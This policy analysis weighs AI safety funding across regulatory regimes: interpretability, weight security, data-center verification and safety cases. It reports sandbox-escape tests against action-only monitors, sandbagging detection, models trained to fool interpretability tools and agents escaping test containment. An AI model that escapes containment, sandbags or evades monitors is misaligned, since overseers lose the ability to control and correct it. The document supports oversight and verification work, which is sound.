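AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version had its safeguards off but still refused in 64% of its test runs. The result suggests that watching actions alone would be a poor substitute if written reasoning became uninformative, so a tool that reads activations is worth more than it would have been a year ago, even with the same error rate. This test does not show that reading the model's reasoning fails, because the monitor never saw it.

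### Access to the model

Companies can use interpretability findings without a law, but the researchers need access to activations. Outsiders can get this access by downloading a model's weights or by persuading a company to grant it. Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for popular downloadable models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released code in *Circuits Updates* for another partial tool, the J++ lens, which reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers.

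Results on small open models may not hold for frontier ones. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether their tool could reveal facts about a writer, such as native language, that an eight-billion-parameter model represented internally but could not reliably report. Claude Opus 4.8 could report most of these facts from the text alone, so the same test would reveal little about Opus.

Researchers inside a company can also lack access to a model. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had transcripts but could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations. Henry builds interpretability tools and may overrate how much they would have helped. OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a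 day before the break-in. Even so, companies should keep a runnable copy of any model involved in a serious incident, and a foundation could ask for this in its agreements with them.

Independent interpretability researchers can also move into AI companies. OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. A funder that wants independent researchers may have to compete with AI companies for them.

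### Evidence for a license or a treaty

A licensing authority could rely on a tool only if its error rates were known. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million answers, the monitor would flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. A company could use the monitor to choose answers for a closer look, but an official who refused a license because of one alarm would probably lose in court.

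Error rates also change from model to model. AISI tried to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, by training simple classifiers on activations. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that early results were very positive but that performance fell on models trained to sandbag. In related work, AISI found that accuracy also fell on a larger model. This was partly because harder tasks produced more genuine mistakes that looked like sandbagging, but accuracy fell on simple tasks too. An authority would have to measure a tool's error rates again for each new generation of models.

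An interpretability tool could be tested by planting hidden goals in copies of a model and checking how many the tool finds. Taylor of AISI thinks auditors can usually find these goals today, partly by reading the model's activations. Goals that arise by accident in training may be harder to find, so the test would probably overstate how many of those the tool would detect.

Treaty inspectors would also have to use the tool on a secret model. The owner could supply activations from a different model, or train the real one until the tool reported nothing suspicious. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists work on provable inference, which aims to show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output. That might prevent a substitution but would not reveal a model trained to fool the tool. An autoencoder also has to start from copies of the model it reads, so inspectors would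 need deep access to the model or would have to trust the owner to build the autoencoder. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that one autoencoder could be reused on lightly modified versions of its original model. Inspectors could therefore build one for each base model, though the reused autoencoder's quality dropped noticeably on the largest model tested.

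As with evaluations, the greatest danger is false assurance. Neel Nanda, a lead author of Google DeepMind's account, is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but says "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Developers can increase this danger by training a model to pass the tool's checks, because the model may learn to produce harmless-looking activations while behaving as before. A grant agreement could require the developer to keep at least one tool out of training and use it only for checking.

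### How much time the research has

A funder's choice among the three products depends heavily on how much time is available. Greenblatt's Plan C leaves a careful company two to nine months, while the treaty scenarios leave about a decade.

Suppose a full account would be worth 10 and take eight years, while better partial tools would be worth 3 and take one year. These figures are invented. If each is worthless unless it is ready before dangerous AI arrives, the full account is the better bet only when

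10 × P(at least 8 years) > 3 × P(at least 1 year)

If the chance of having at least one year is 90%, the chance of having eight would have to exceed 27% to justify the longer program. The AI Futures Project gives its own Plan A a 5 to 20% chance, so the prospect of a treaty alone would not be enough. A funder who expects AI progress to slow for other reasons could still favor the longer program.

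AI systems might also do eight years of research in much less time. This is the best argument for starting long-term work even in a race, since human researchers could prepare the questions and tests. But the researchers would then depend on AI systems to explain how AI systems work, and would need a way to check the explanations before they had a full account to compare them with.

| Product | Light regulation | Strict licensing | International treaty |
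|---|---|---|---|
| Full account of mechanisms | Very low, because it would probably come too late | Low, since a review adds only weeks or months | Potentially the highest, if the slowdown lasts |
| Partial tools | High where a company wants to find faults | Useful for leads, but rarely enough for a refusal | Useful to each state at home, but hard for rivals to trust |
| Monitors in daily use | High at a careful company | High once the authority knows their error rates | Useful at home, and between rivals only with proof of what ran |

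Interpretability as a whole may therefore hold its value across all three regimes, even though a program that aims to explain models fully could be nearly worthless under light regulation. Researchers are the most durable part of the investment because they can change projects. Both leading teams moved researchers from full explanation to practical tools, and some of them could move back under a treaty.

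### Whether the field already has enough money

A skeptic can make a good case that there is more interpretability research than its results justify. After years of work, the two best-known teams have abandoned full explanation as their main goal. Their newest tool produces made-up details, and reading activations has been no better than reading the transcript for determining what a model would have done otherwise. Frontier companies also have reasons to pay for tools that find faults in their products, so a foundation's money might only replace theirs.

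The best reply is that the tools can be useful without explaining everything. Companies already use them in audits before release, and the Russian answers show that a partly unreliable description can still help people find a real fault. Nanda doubts that any current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks that helping with the systems that come before it "would be enough to justify investment". Henry argues that reading models' internals is worthwhile whether the odds of catastrophe are high or low, but accepts that the odds should affect how much to spend, which matters to a board with four other practices to fund.

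A foundation shouldn't pay another team at a frontier company to build interpretability tools that the company would build anyway. It could pay outsiders to measure how often those tools are wrong, because developers have less reason to publish their own tools' failures and a licensing authority would need the figures. It could also support independent groups such as the nonprofit Transluce. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes Transluce's plan to train one AI model on a large collection of experiments on another. The trained model would answer questions about the other model and produce data that people can use to check those answers.

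Perhaps a tenth of the interpretability budget could go to the long-term work that companies have dropped. The board would probably lose that money in a fast race. Under a treaty, though, researchers would have years to use the results, and training a new group from nothing would take a long time.

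## Assessing the security of models and research

Interpretability researchers need access to a model's activations, while security engineers try to let as few people and programs as possible access the model at all. In the fictional example, security was the robust choice because it scored 5, 6 and 6. Real security work may not score so evenly, depending on what the money is spent to protect.

| What needs protection | How protection fails | What could follow |
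|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone copies a very large file | The thief runs the model without filters or monitoring |
| Research methods | Someone reads a document, recruits an employee or overhears a conversation | A rival builds better models of its own |
| Training computers | Someone breaks in and alters the data or code | The developer trains a model with a hidden flaw |
| Systems that AI agents can reach | An agent finds an opening | The agent takes data or attacks outsiders |

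Stealing weights is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately. But a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which gives defenders a chance to notice the theft or slow it down. If a data center's outgoing connection carried at most 100 kilobytes a second, two terabytes would take about 231 days to leave, while a 1,000-word description of a training method would take less than a tenth of a second.

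Methods are therefore much harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 ways to steal them. Participants in the report's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A stolen method is also useful for longer than a stolen model, because a rival can apply it to every later model it builds, although it needs its own chips, data and engineers to do so.

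The computers used to train models need protection from tampering as well as theft, since an attacker who altered the training data could affect a model that the developer later sold to a government. Developers also need to contain their AI agents, and a company that is very good at stopping thieves could still fail to do this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test that should have contained them, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a configuration error at an outside testing provider let Claude models reach real computer systems.

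### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale that most of the field now uses for protecting model weights. The scale defines each level by the attacker a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and off laptops, outside security reviews |
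| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access to weights, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Weights on isolated networks except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

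The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software defenses could still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe or plugs in the wrong cable. (RAND found one on sale for $180 that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.)

"Stop" here means "probably stop", and attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A board should therefore ask both which level a company has reached and how many attempts it expects to face.

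RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and cheap and others thought would interfere with legitimate work without stopping theft. The scale describes a goal well, but it is weaker evidence that a given list of measures will achieve it.

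### Where companies stand and what more would cost

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3 but gives no source for the estimate, which may be too high. SL3 is supposed to stop highly capable criminals, but *After Mythos*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that most frontier companies are vulnerable to them as well as to states.

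Recent lapses are also a reason for some caution. In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before the company intended, and Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April, unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began its limited release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports no theft of weights in these cases. It also credits Anthropic with some measures close to SL4, including limits on outgoing data, though Anthropic enforces these limits on its network and SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

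Companies' security ambitions have grown. In 2025, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Google DeepMind planned for SL4 at most, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic was then the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights from states. Its 2026 policy, described in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recommends SL4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, but Anthropic has not promised to do this alone.

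Anthropic's public roadmap gives some idea of how long security improvements take. The company aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security upgrades by July 1, 2027. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years, when it thinks powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. Most of the effort went into measuring how much the restrictions would slow people down, and the team largely postponed work on physical security.

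RAND wrote in mid-2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In May 2025, the SL5 Task Force was aiming to make it possible for American labs within three years, according to a talk titled *Security*. That deadline falls in spring 2028, about halfway through a three-year grant made now. Meeting it may depend more on construction than on software. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building in security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, which is sometimes impossible. Each large data center finished without these features makes the higher security levels harder to reach.

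Lost productivity could be the largest cost. If a lab had 2,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, and isolation reduced their output by 10%, it would lose $200 million of work a year. These figures are invented, but a foundation can't pay for SL5 at even one company. OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion in March, so it doesn't need a grant to improve its security.

### A lead that someone can steal

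Under light regulation, the main safety argument for security is that it protects a careful company's lead. In Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company has two to nine months for safety work. If a competitor stole its weights in the first week, the company would lose most of that time and might feel it had to start racing again.

The company can use the extra time only if nobody steals the model, and it must also choose to spend that time on safety. A careless company would probably use a well-protected lead to build the next model sooner. Even then, security helps by keeping a powerful model away from people who would remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Security therefore has a higher minimum value than behavior tests, which do almost no good if the company ignores the results.

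None of this requires legal power, and companies have a commercial reason to protect an expensive product. But they will probably stop short of SL4 if left alone, because the company would bear the full burden of slower research, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Customers also can't see how secure a company is, so they can't reward it for improving.

### Stolen models under a license or a treaty

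If an authority refuses to approve a model because it is too dangerous, the developer still has the weights, and they can still be stolen. A model that officials have called dangerous is an obvious target. Licensing could therefore increase the number of powerful models that stay unreleased for weeks or months and need guarding. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies protect higher-risk internal models more strongly than their public ones, starting with a standard that could stop most state operations. An authority could make this a license condition if the license covered models before release.

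The authority would need proof that the protection works, so it would have to send skilled people to try to steal what is being protected. These testers should work on the company's premises, because giving the government a copy of the weights would create another copy to steal. The authority would also need common terms for describing the results. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) summarizes a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centers by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body. According to a separate RAND study of security rules in seven American compliance systems, in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, overly strict requirements could shut out small firms. An authority could reduce this problem by requiring stronger security for more dangerous models.

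A theft could do even more damage to a treaty. If the United States and China agreed on a maximum level of capability and a third country stole a model at that level, the third country could train it further without inspections or any obligation to stop. Either treaty party could also give a model to an ally and claim it was stolen. Secure, tamper-resistant logs would help the other party determine whether the claim was true.

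An isolated building that only vetted citizens may enter can protect model weights, but it can also hide the training of a forbidden model. Foreign inspectors are among the people such a building is meant to keep out. Engineers would have to design for both security and inspection, for instance by letting inspectors count chips and seal measuring devices without giving them a connection to the weights.

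Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a prototype the company built to check whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic wants it mainly to detect attackers who tamper with a model after training. Treaty inspectors could use a similar check to confirm that a model is the one its owner declared. They would need to verify the hardware themselves, since Anthropic's version relies on Anthropic to run it honestly. The check also would not reveal a second, undeclared model running elsewhere.

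### Published weights and distillation

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding any one copy is pointless, as RAND acknowledges. Published models also reduce the benefit of securing closed ones. Suppose a rival would steal a closed model after two months under today's protection and after 12 months under better protection. If someone publishes an equally capable model after eight months, the better protection delays the rival by six months, not ten. The closer published models are to the frontier, the less a funder should pay to protect a lead. Containing agents remains useful after publication, because whoever runs a published model can still limit which systems its agents reach.

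Weight security doesn't stop distillation either, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights and may look like an ordinary customer.

In February, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a customer asking ten questions a day would reach in under ten weeks. A limit on each account would therefore do little to stop this unless Anthropic could tell that the accounts were connected.

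On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies' advisory identified which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. The agencies wrote, as quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

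It is less certain how much of Chinese progress distillation explains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He might be right about future models, but better detection will not remove what a model has already learned.

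Several of the six companies publish their models' weights. An ability could therefore pass from a closed American model to a Chinese one by distillation, and from there to anyone who downloads the weights, without a break-in. Companies can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, sharing information about fraudulent accounts and showing less of a model's reasoning. But honest customers lose some privacy, and users who can't see the reasoning have a harder time noticing when it is bad. These measures slow distillation but probably can't end it while companies sell access to the public.

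### Secrecy about methods

A company can also cite security to avoid scrutiny. Internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones, and outsiders can see very little of how companies use them. Anthropic may well have been sincere in saying it redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers, but readers had no way to check.

Stricter protection for methods makes it harder for employees to report dangerous work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for methods, matching the five for weights. The second level includes protection for whistleblowers. The fourth adds reviews of what employees publish, rules about their travel and relationships, and surveillance to detect disloyalty. The fifth could require staff to live on site. Under those conditions, an employee who saw dangerous work would find it hard to tell anyone outside, even if the whistleblower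 protections formally remained. The report takes no position on which methods companies should keep secret.

Kokotajlo's Plan A makes methods public but keeps model weights inaccessible, even to the researchers who work on the models. Researchers at competing companies could then notice a company's risky training practice and object. They understand the work better than most officials and have every reason to speak up. Under this plan, a foundation's past spending on keeping methods secret could do harm, because an organization built around secrecy might resist publication or hide things from inspectors.

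In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, the reader who wanted nuclear-style controls on AI research argued against publishing it, citing history. Google published the transformer design, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. The reader believes that most technological progress over the past 200 years has come from people giving their discoveries away, so preventing this would be the most effective way to slow AI. Under the reader's proposal, American and Chinese researchers with security clearance would work in each other's labs, and passing results to anyone else would be a serious crime. The reader thinks that if AI continues to progress as it is now, there is a 98% chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control. On that view, the benefits of public scrutiny are small compared with the benefit of any delay.

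Kokotajlo replied that Plan A already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of such progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, limits on data centers would slow most of it even if every method were public. A third asked what would happen if both governments secretly learned how to build superintelligence cheaply. Either could then run it without the other knowing, so the agreement might collapse just when it mattered most. This commenter had no real answer except that the delay before that point would still be valuable.

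The argument for secrecy is strongest for discoveries that would let someone build a dangerous system with a small number of chips, because nobody could retract such a discovery or keep count of the chips. It is much weaker for ordinary training methods, which leak anyway. Keeping those methods from the public isn't worthwhile if foreign spies can still get them. A sensible rule would be to publish most methods, show the rest to independent evaluators, and restrict only those that sharply reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities. Somebody would have to decide which methods to restrict, and companies would be tempted to include work that embarrasses them.

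### Security spending that lasts

| Spending | Light regulation | Strict licensing | Treaty that publishes methods | Treaty that restricts methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | High, especially at a careful company with a lead | High | High | High |
| Containing agents | High | High | High | High |
| Preventing tampering with training | High | High | High | High |
| Keeping methods secret | Mixed, because it protects a lead but hides mistakes | Useful if the authority can see everything | None or harmful | High |
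| Sealed sites with no provision for inspectors | Useful against theft | Low | Harmful | Harmful |

Protecting weights, containing agents and preventing tampering seem the most robust practices on the board's list. Protecting weights would also be useful to a national project. The exception is MIRI's sabotage case, where better security could provoke an early attack. The high ratings for protecting weights also assume that closed models stay well ahead of published ones. If that gap closed, the board should move money from protecting weights to containing agents and preparing for misuse.

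Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an organization could protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods at only the second. This combination suits a funder that doesn't know which regime is coming. For methods, the second level means encrypted devices, sharing on a need-to-know basis and careful procedures when employees leave. A company could relax these measures quickly if a treaty required publication, whereas strict secrecy takes years to build and may be hard to dismantle once careers and buildings depend on it.

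Since the companies can afford their own protection, a foundation should pay for work that no single company has much reason to do. It could hire independent teams to try to steal models and research, and publish how often they succeed but not their methods. It could also fund open designs for hardware that limits outgoing data, and train security engineers who could later work for a regulator. The most urgent project is probably a data center design that protects against theft while allowing inspections, because companies are building data centers now.

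## Identifying investments that pay only under one regime

A data center that guards against theft and has room for inspectors would be useful in most futures, because it would still prevent theft if no inspectors came. A device that only an inspector would use could be very valuable under a treaty but almost worthless without one, which makes it a regime-specific bet.

A board can identify these investments by completing the sentence "Nobody can use this unless ..." The ending has to name a legal power, a buyer or a counterpart; "unless the government gets serious about AI" is too vague. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a similar complaint about Plan A, in which an alarmed president quickly compels the labs to cooperate and commits the country to a decade-long agreement. But private companies own the labs and data centers, Congress controls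 laws and spending, and courts decide property claims. A grantee who says the president could order companies to install a device may also be depending on Congress and the courts.

| Investment | Nobody can use it unless ... | What would be left otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty inspection devices | Rival governments let each other into their data centers | Some uses in security and export control |
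| Chips that a rival can switch off | Rival governments both accept that risk | A security hole |
| Procedures written for one licensing bill | Congress passes that bill | Text that another bill might borrow |
| License reviewers | An authority can refuse a license | People who can review companies' own risk reports |
| A company's voluntary commitment | Its leaders still want to keep it | A model for a law |
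| A small safety team inside a company | The leaders give it compute and act on its findings | Trained people who can go elsewhere |

### Checking that a data center is not training

A treaty might ban training new models but let companies keep selling the ones they have. Counting a company's chips can't show whether it is complying, since the same chips can train models and run them. But training moves far more data than running a model does. Racks of chips repeatedly exchange corrections to every number in the model during training, while running a finished model mostly means receiving and sending text.

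Inspectors could limit how fast data leaves each rack, which would slow training across racks far more than it would slow text output. One round of training updates for a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, at one byte per parameter. Sending it at 10 megabytes a second would take 28 hours, while the same link could carry more than a million words of text every second.

A determined developer could get around much of this. If it compressed the corrections fortyfold and exchanged them only after every five minutes of computing, each exchange would take about 42 minutes. Training would be roughly nine times slower but still possible.

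Erasing the racks' memory regularly would make this harder, because each rack would lose its training progress. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how an inspector could confirm the erasure. The operator fills the memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the inspector supplies. The inspector then requests the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. A rack that returns the right numbers in time must have stored them, which leaves almost no room for anything else. The operator can then reload an approved model.

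Amodo Design ran the full procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and measured parts of it on a server with Nvidia's H200 chips. From these results it estimated that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes if the disks were excluded, so a daily wipe would take up about 3% of the tray's operating time. Including the disks would raise that to about 24 hours, leaving no time for the tray to operate. Moving the disks out of the trays might solve this, and Amodo Design plans to look into it.

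Inspectors could also use network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on a data center's external connections would cost less than 0.01% of the center's price, and taps on its internal traffic about 0.2 to 1.5%. For a $10 billion center, that is less than $1 million for the external taps and $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones. Automated stock trading already uses similar equipment. Copper cables are harder to tap than optical ones, and Cankaya expects that manufacturing taps for copper could not begin for at least a year.

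### Audits that reveal only an answer

An inspector who could read all this traffic would learn the company's secrets and its customers' conversations. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, proposes an audit that avoids this:

1. Taps calculate a digital fingerprint of each piece of traffic and send only the fingerprints to the inspecting government.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
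3. The inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator loads the matching data into a sealed computing facility in its own building. If the operator has altered the data, the fingerprints won't match.
4. The facility checks the data against the treaty's rules and releases only an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand, such as "no violation".

Each government uses its own processors, and the two sets check each other's results, so neither government has to trust the other's chips. The only parts both must trust are simple optical ones that control where data can go, and engineers from either side can take these apart.

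Random checks can catch rare violations. If one in 100,000 of a government's computing jobs broke the rules, checking 500,000 jobs at random would find at least one violation with a probability of 1 − 0.99999^500,000, or about 99.3%.

A failed check could also come from a software fault or a cosmic ray. The two governments would need an agreed way to investigate failures. Otherwise, a cheat could blame every failure on the equipment, and an honest operator's malfunction could wreck the treaty. The audit also can't find undeclared data centers.

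Kokotajlo describes a more ambitious audit in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Chinese auditors would bring a device running their own AI systems into an American data center. The AIs would look through everything and report only whether the operator had broken a rule. Afterward, the AIs would be deleted and the auditors would destroy the device. Kokotajlo says the technology doesn't really exist yet. It would be most useful under a treaty that kept research secret.

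### Costs, prototypes and a possible counterpart

According to Kokotajlo, developing and making the initial hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data center. Cankaya's upper estimate for internal taps alone is 1.5%, so monitoring could add more than 1%.

Estimates of how soon verification technology could be ready depend on how much effort goes into it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimated that verifying rules on data centers could be possible within a few years, with serious effort. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the technology was one to two years away. Kokotajlo thinks a crash program could have new, transparent data centers working in 6 to 18 months. So far, engineers have tested only separate parts of such a system.

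A foundation can't spend billions, but it can fund demonstrations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that blocks hidden messages in a data center's outgoing traffic, and estimates that a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Five engineers at $300,000 a year each would cost $500,000 for four months.

These devices would still need a Chinese government willing to use them. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military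 AI*). Neither agreement lets anyone inspect a data center.

Researchers have made more progress. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reported after an early workshop that mainland China had essentially no research community working on AI treaty verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has both Chinese and Western authors, has since examined the possibilities and limits of cooperation on verification between the two countries. A funder who wants Chinese engineers to trust a device should probably involve some of them before the design is final.

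The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how governments would see each other's compute but has no procedures for making decisions. Kokotajlo accepts that the countries would at first argue heatedly over each case. Former arms negotiators could draft a procedure for much less than a prototype would cost.

### Data centers built to be destroyed

If the Plan A deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centers built since it began, to keep a new race from going faster than the old one. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes such a collapse as a bigger and more underrated danger than a covert project. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how much faster a new race could go if those centers survived. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase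 makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (625 times faster).

Kokotajlo suggests two ways for each side to destroy the other's new centers. Chips could stop working unless they keep receiving codes from the rival government. Or each country could build its centers in a third country within the other's reach, such as Mongolia for American centers and Canada for Chinese ones. If the deal failed, the rival could move to seize the centers, and their operators would presumably destroy the chips first. Both methods are meant to avoid missile strikes on American or Chinese soil.

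Forethought doubts that a government could detect a violation and destroy the centers quickly enough, and doubts even more that it would choose to. If the United States cheated, China would lose its own centers if it destroyed the American ones, but could keep its own if it joined the race. Forethought leans toward limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, because adding chips later is much easier than persuading anyone to destroy them.

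A funder should be especially careful with the switch-off codes. Without a treaty, a chip that Beijing can disable is a serious weakness in an American hospital or power company, so installing the codes early would do harm. Paying engineers to study on paper how the codes might fail would be cheap and much safer.

### Safety cases and the people who judge them

Under strict licensing, a company would probably have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

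Astral Codex Ten outlines how Plan A would justify running AI systems as capable as the best human experts before anyone was sure of their goals. The argument relies mainly on containment. Its main claim is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe while it runs in a particular data center.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The weights cannot leave | The outgoing link carries one kilobyte a second, so two terabytes would take 63 years, and guards search everyone for drives | Is there another way out? |
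| Someone would notice a harmful action | AIs from other companies watch everything the model does and alert people | How many planted attacks did they miss? |
| The model cannot defeat the protections | Teams of people and AIs have tried to break out and failed | Did the testers draw out the model's full ability? |

A reviewer has to check each claim and judge whether the claims hold together. If each protection had a one-in-ten chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail one time in a thousand. But a model that had hidden its hacking ability during testing might defeat all three, so the true risk could be closer to one in ten. The reviewer also has to check whether the case fits the intended use. A kilobyte a second is only about 170 words a second, which may be enough for a research site but not for a company with a million customers. Astral Codex Ten adds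 that none of these protections would contain a true superintelligence.

An approval standard sets how strong the evidence must be and what reviewers should do when it is uncertain. Without one, two reviewers could read the same case and reach opposite decisions. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail through national regulators mistakenly approving dangerous AI systems, and that this is most likely to happen early on, when they have had the least time to learn. This is a good reason to train reviewers before a licensing law passes.

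The fictional example gave license review staff a payoff of only 1 under light regulation, which may be too low for people who can judge a safety case. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are close to this work, although METR can't refuse a license. Application forms, deadlines and appeal rules depend much more on the text of one law. A foundation could pay people now to review real risk reports against a draft standard, and leave the forms until a bill is close to passing.

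### Promises and small teams under light regulation

When companies make the decisions, a funder can try to persuade them to make safety commitments or train people to join their safety teams. This work doesn't require new laws, but it depends on what a few executives want.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to getting 20%. In 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

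Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise and presents many stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. A board that had counted on the pause would have lost that protection just as the models were becoming more dangerous, even if Anthropic is right that one company's pause would achieve little if the others kept going.

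Companies do sometimes make sacrifices for safety, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Voluntary commitments can also become law, so that they no longer depend on a company's goodwill. Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and follow it. A funder should therefore favor promises that a legislature could copy, which specify an amount and a date and let an outsider check compliance. OpenAI's Superalignment promise specified an amount of computing power, but nobody outside the company could check whether the team was receiving it.

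A researcher's skills are more likely to last than a company's commitment to a safety team. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving to continue similar work. Training someone for an internal safety team therefore depends less on one regime than funding the team itself, particularly if that person can later review licenses.

### When a specific bet is worth making

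An investment that pays off under only one regime can still be worth making if someone has to build it before it is needed, it costs little for what it could achieve, and few others are funding it.

Suppose an inspection device takes three years to develop, and the United States and China sign a treaty in December 2027. Work that began today would finish in December 2029, two years too late. The latest useful starting date is:

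latest start = signing date + time the parties will wait − development time

The work had to begin by December 2024, or by December 2025 if the parties would wait a year. Both dates have passed, so the device is useless for this treaty unless someone has already started.

The board doesn't know when a treaty would be signed. Suppose it estimates a 2% chance of a signing in December 2027 and an 8% chance of one in December 2029, and assumes the parties won't wait for the device. If work starts now, the device will be ready for the later treaty. If the foundation waits a year, when the prospects might be clearer, the device will miss both dates. The foundation would save a year's spending but lose the investment's entire value.

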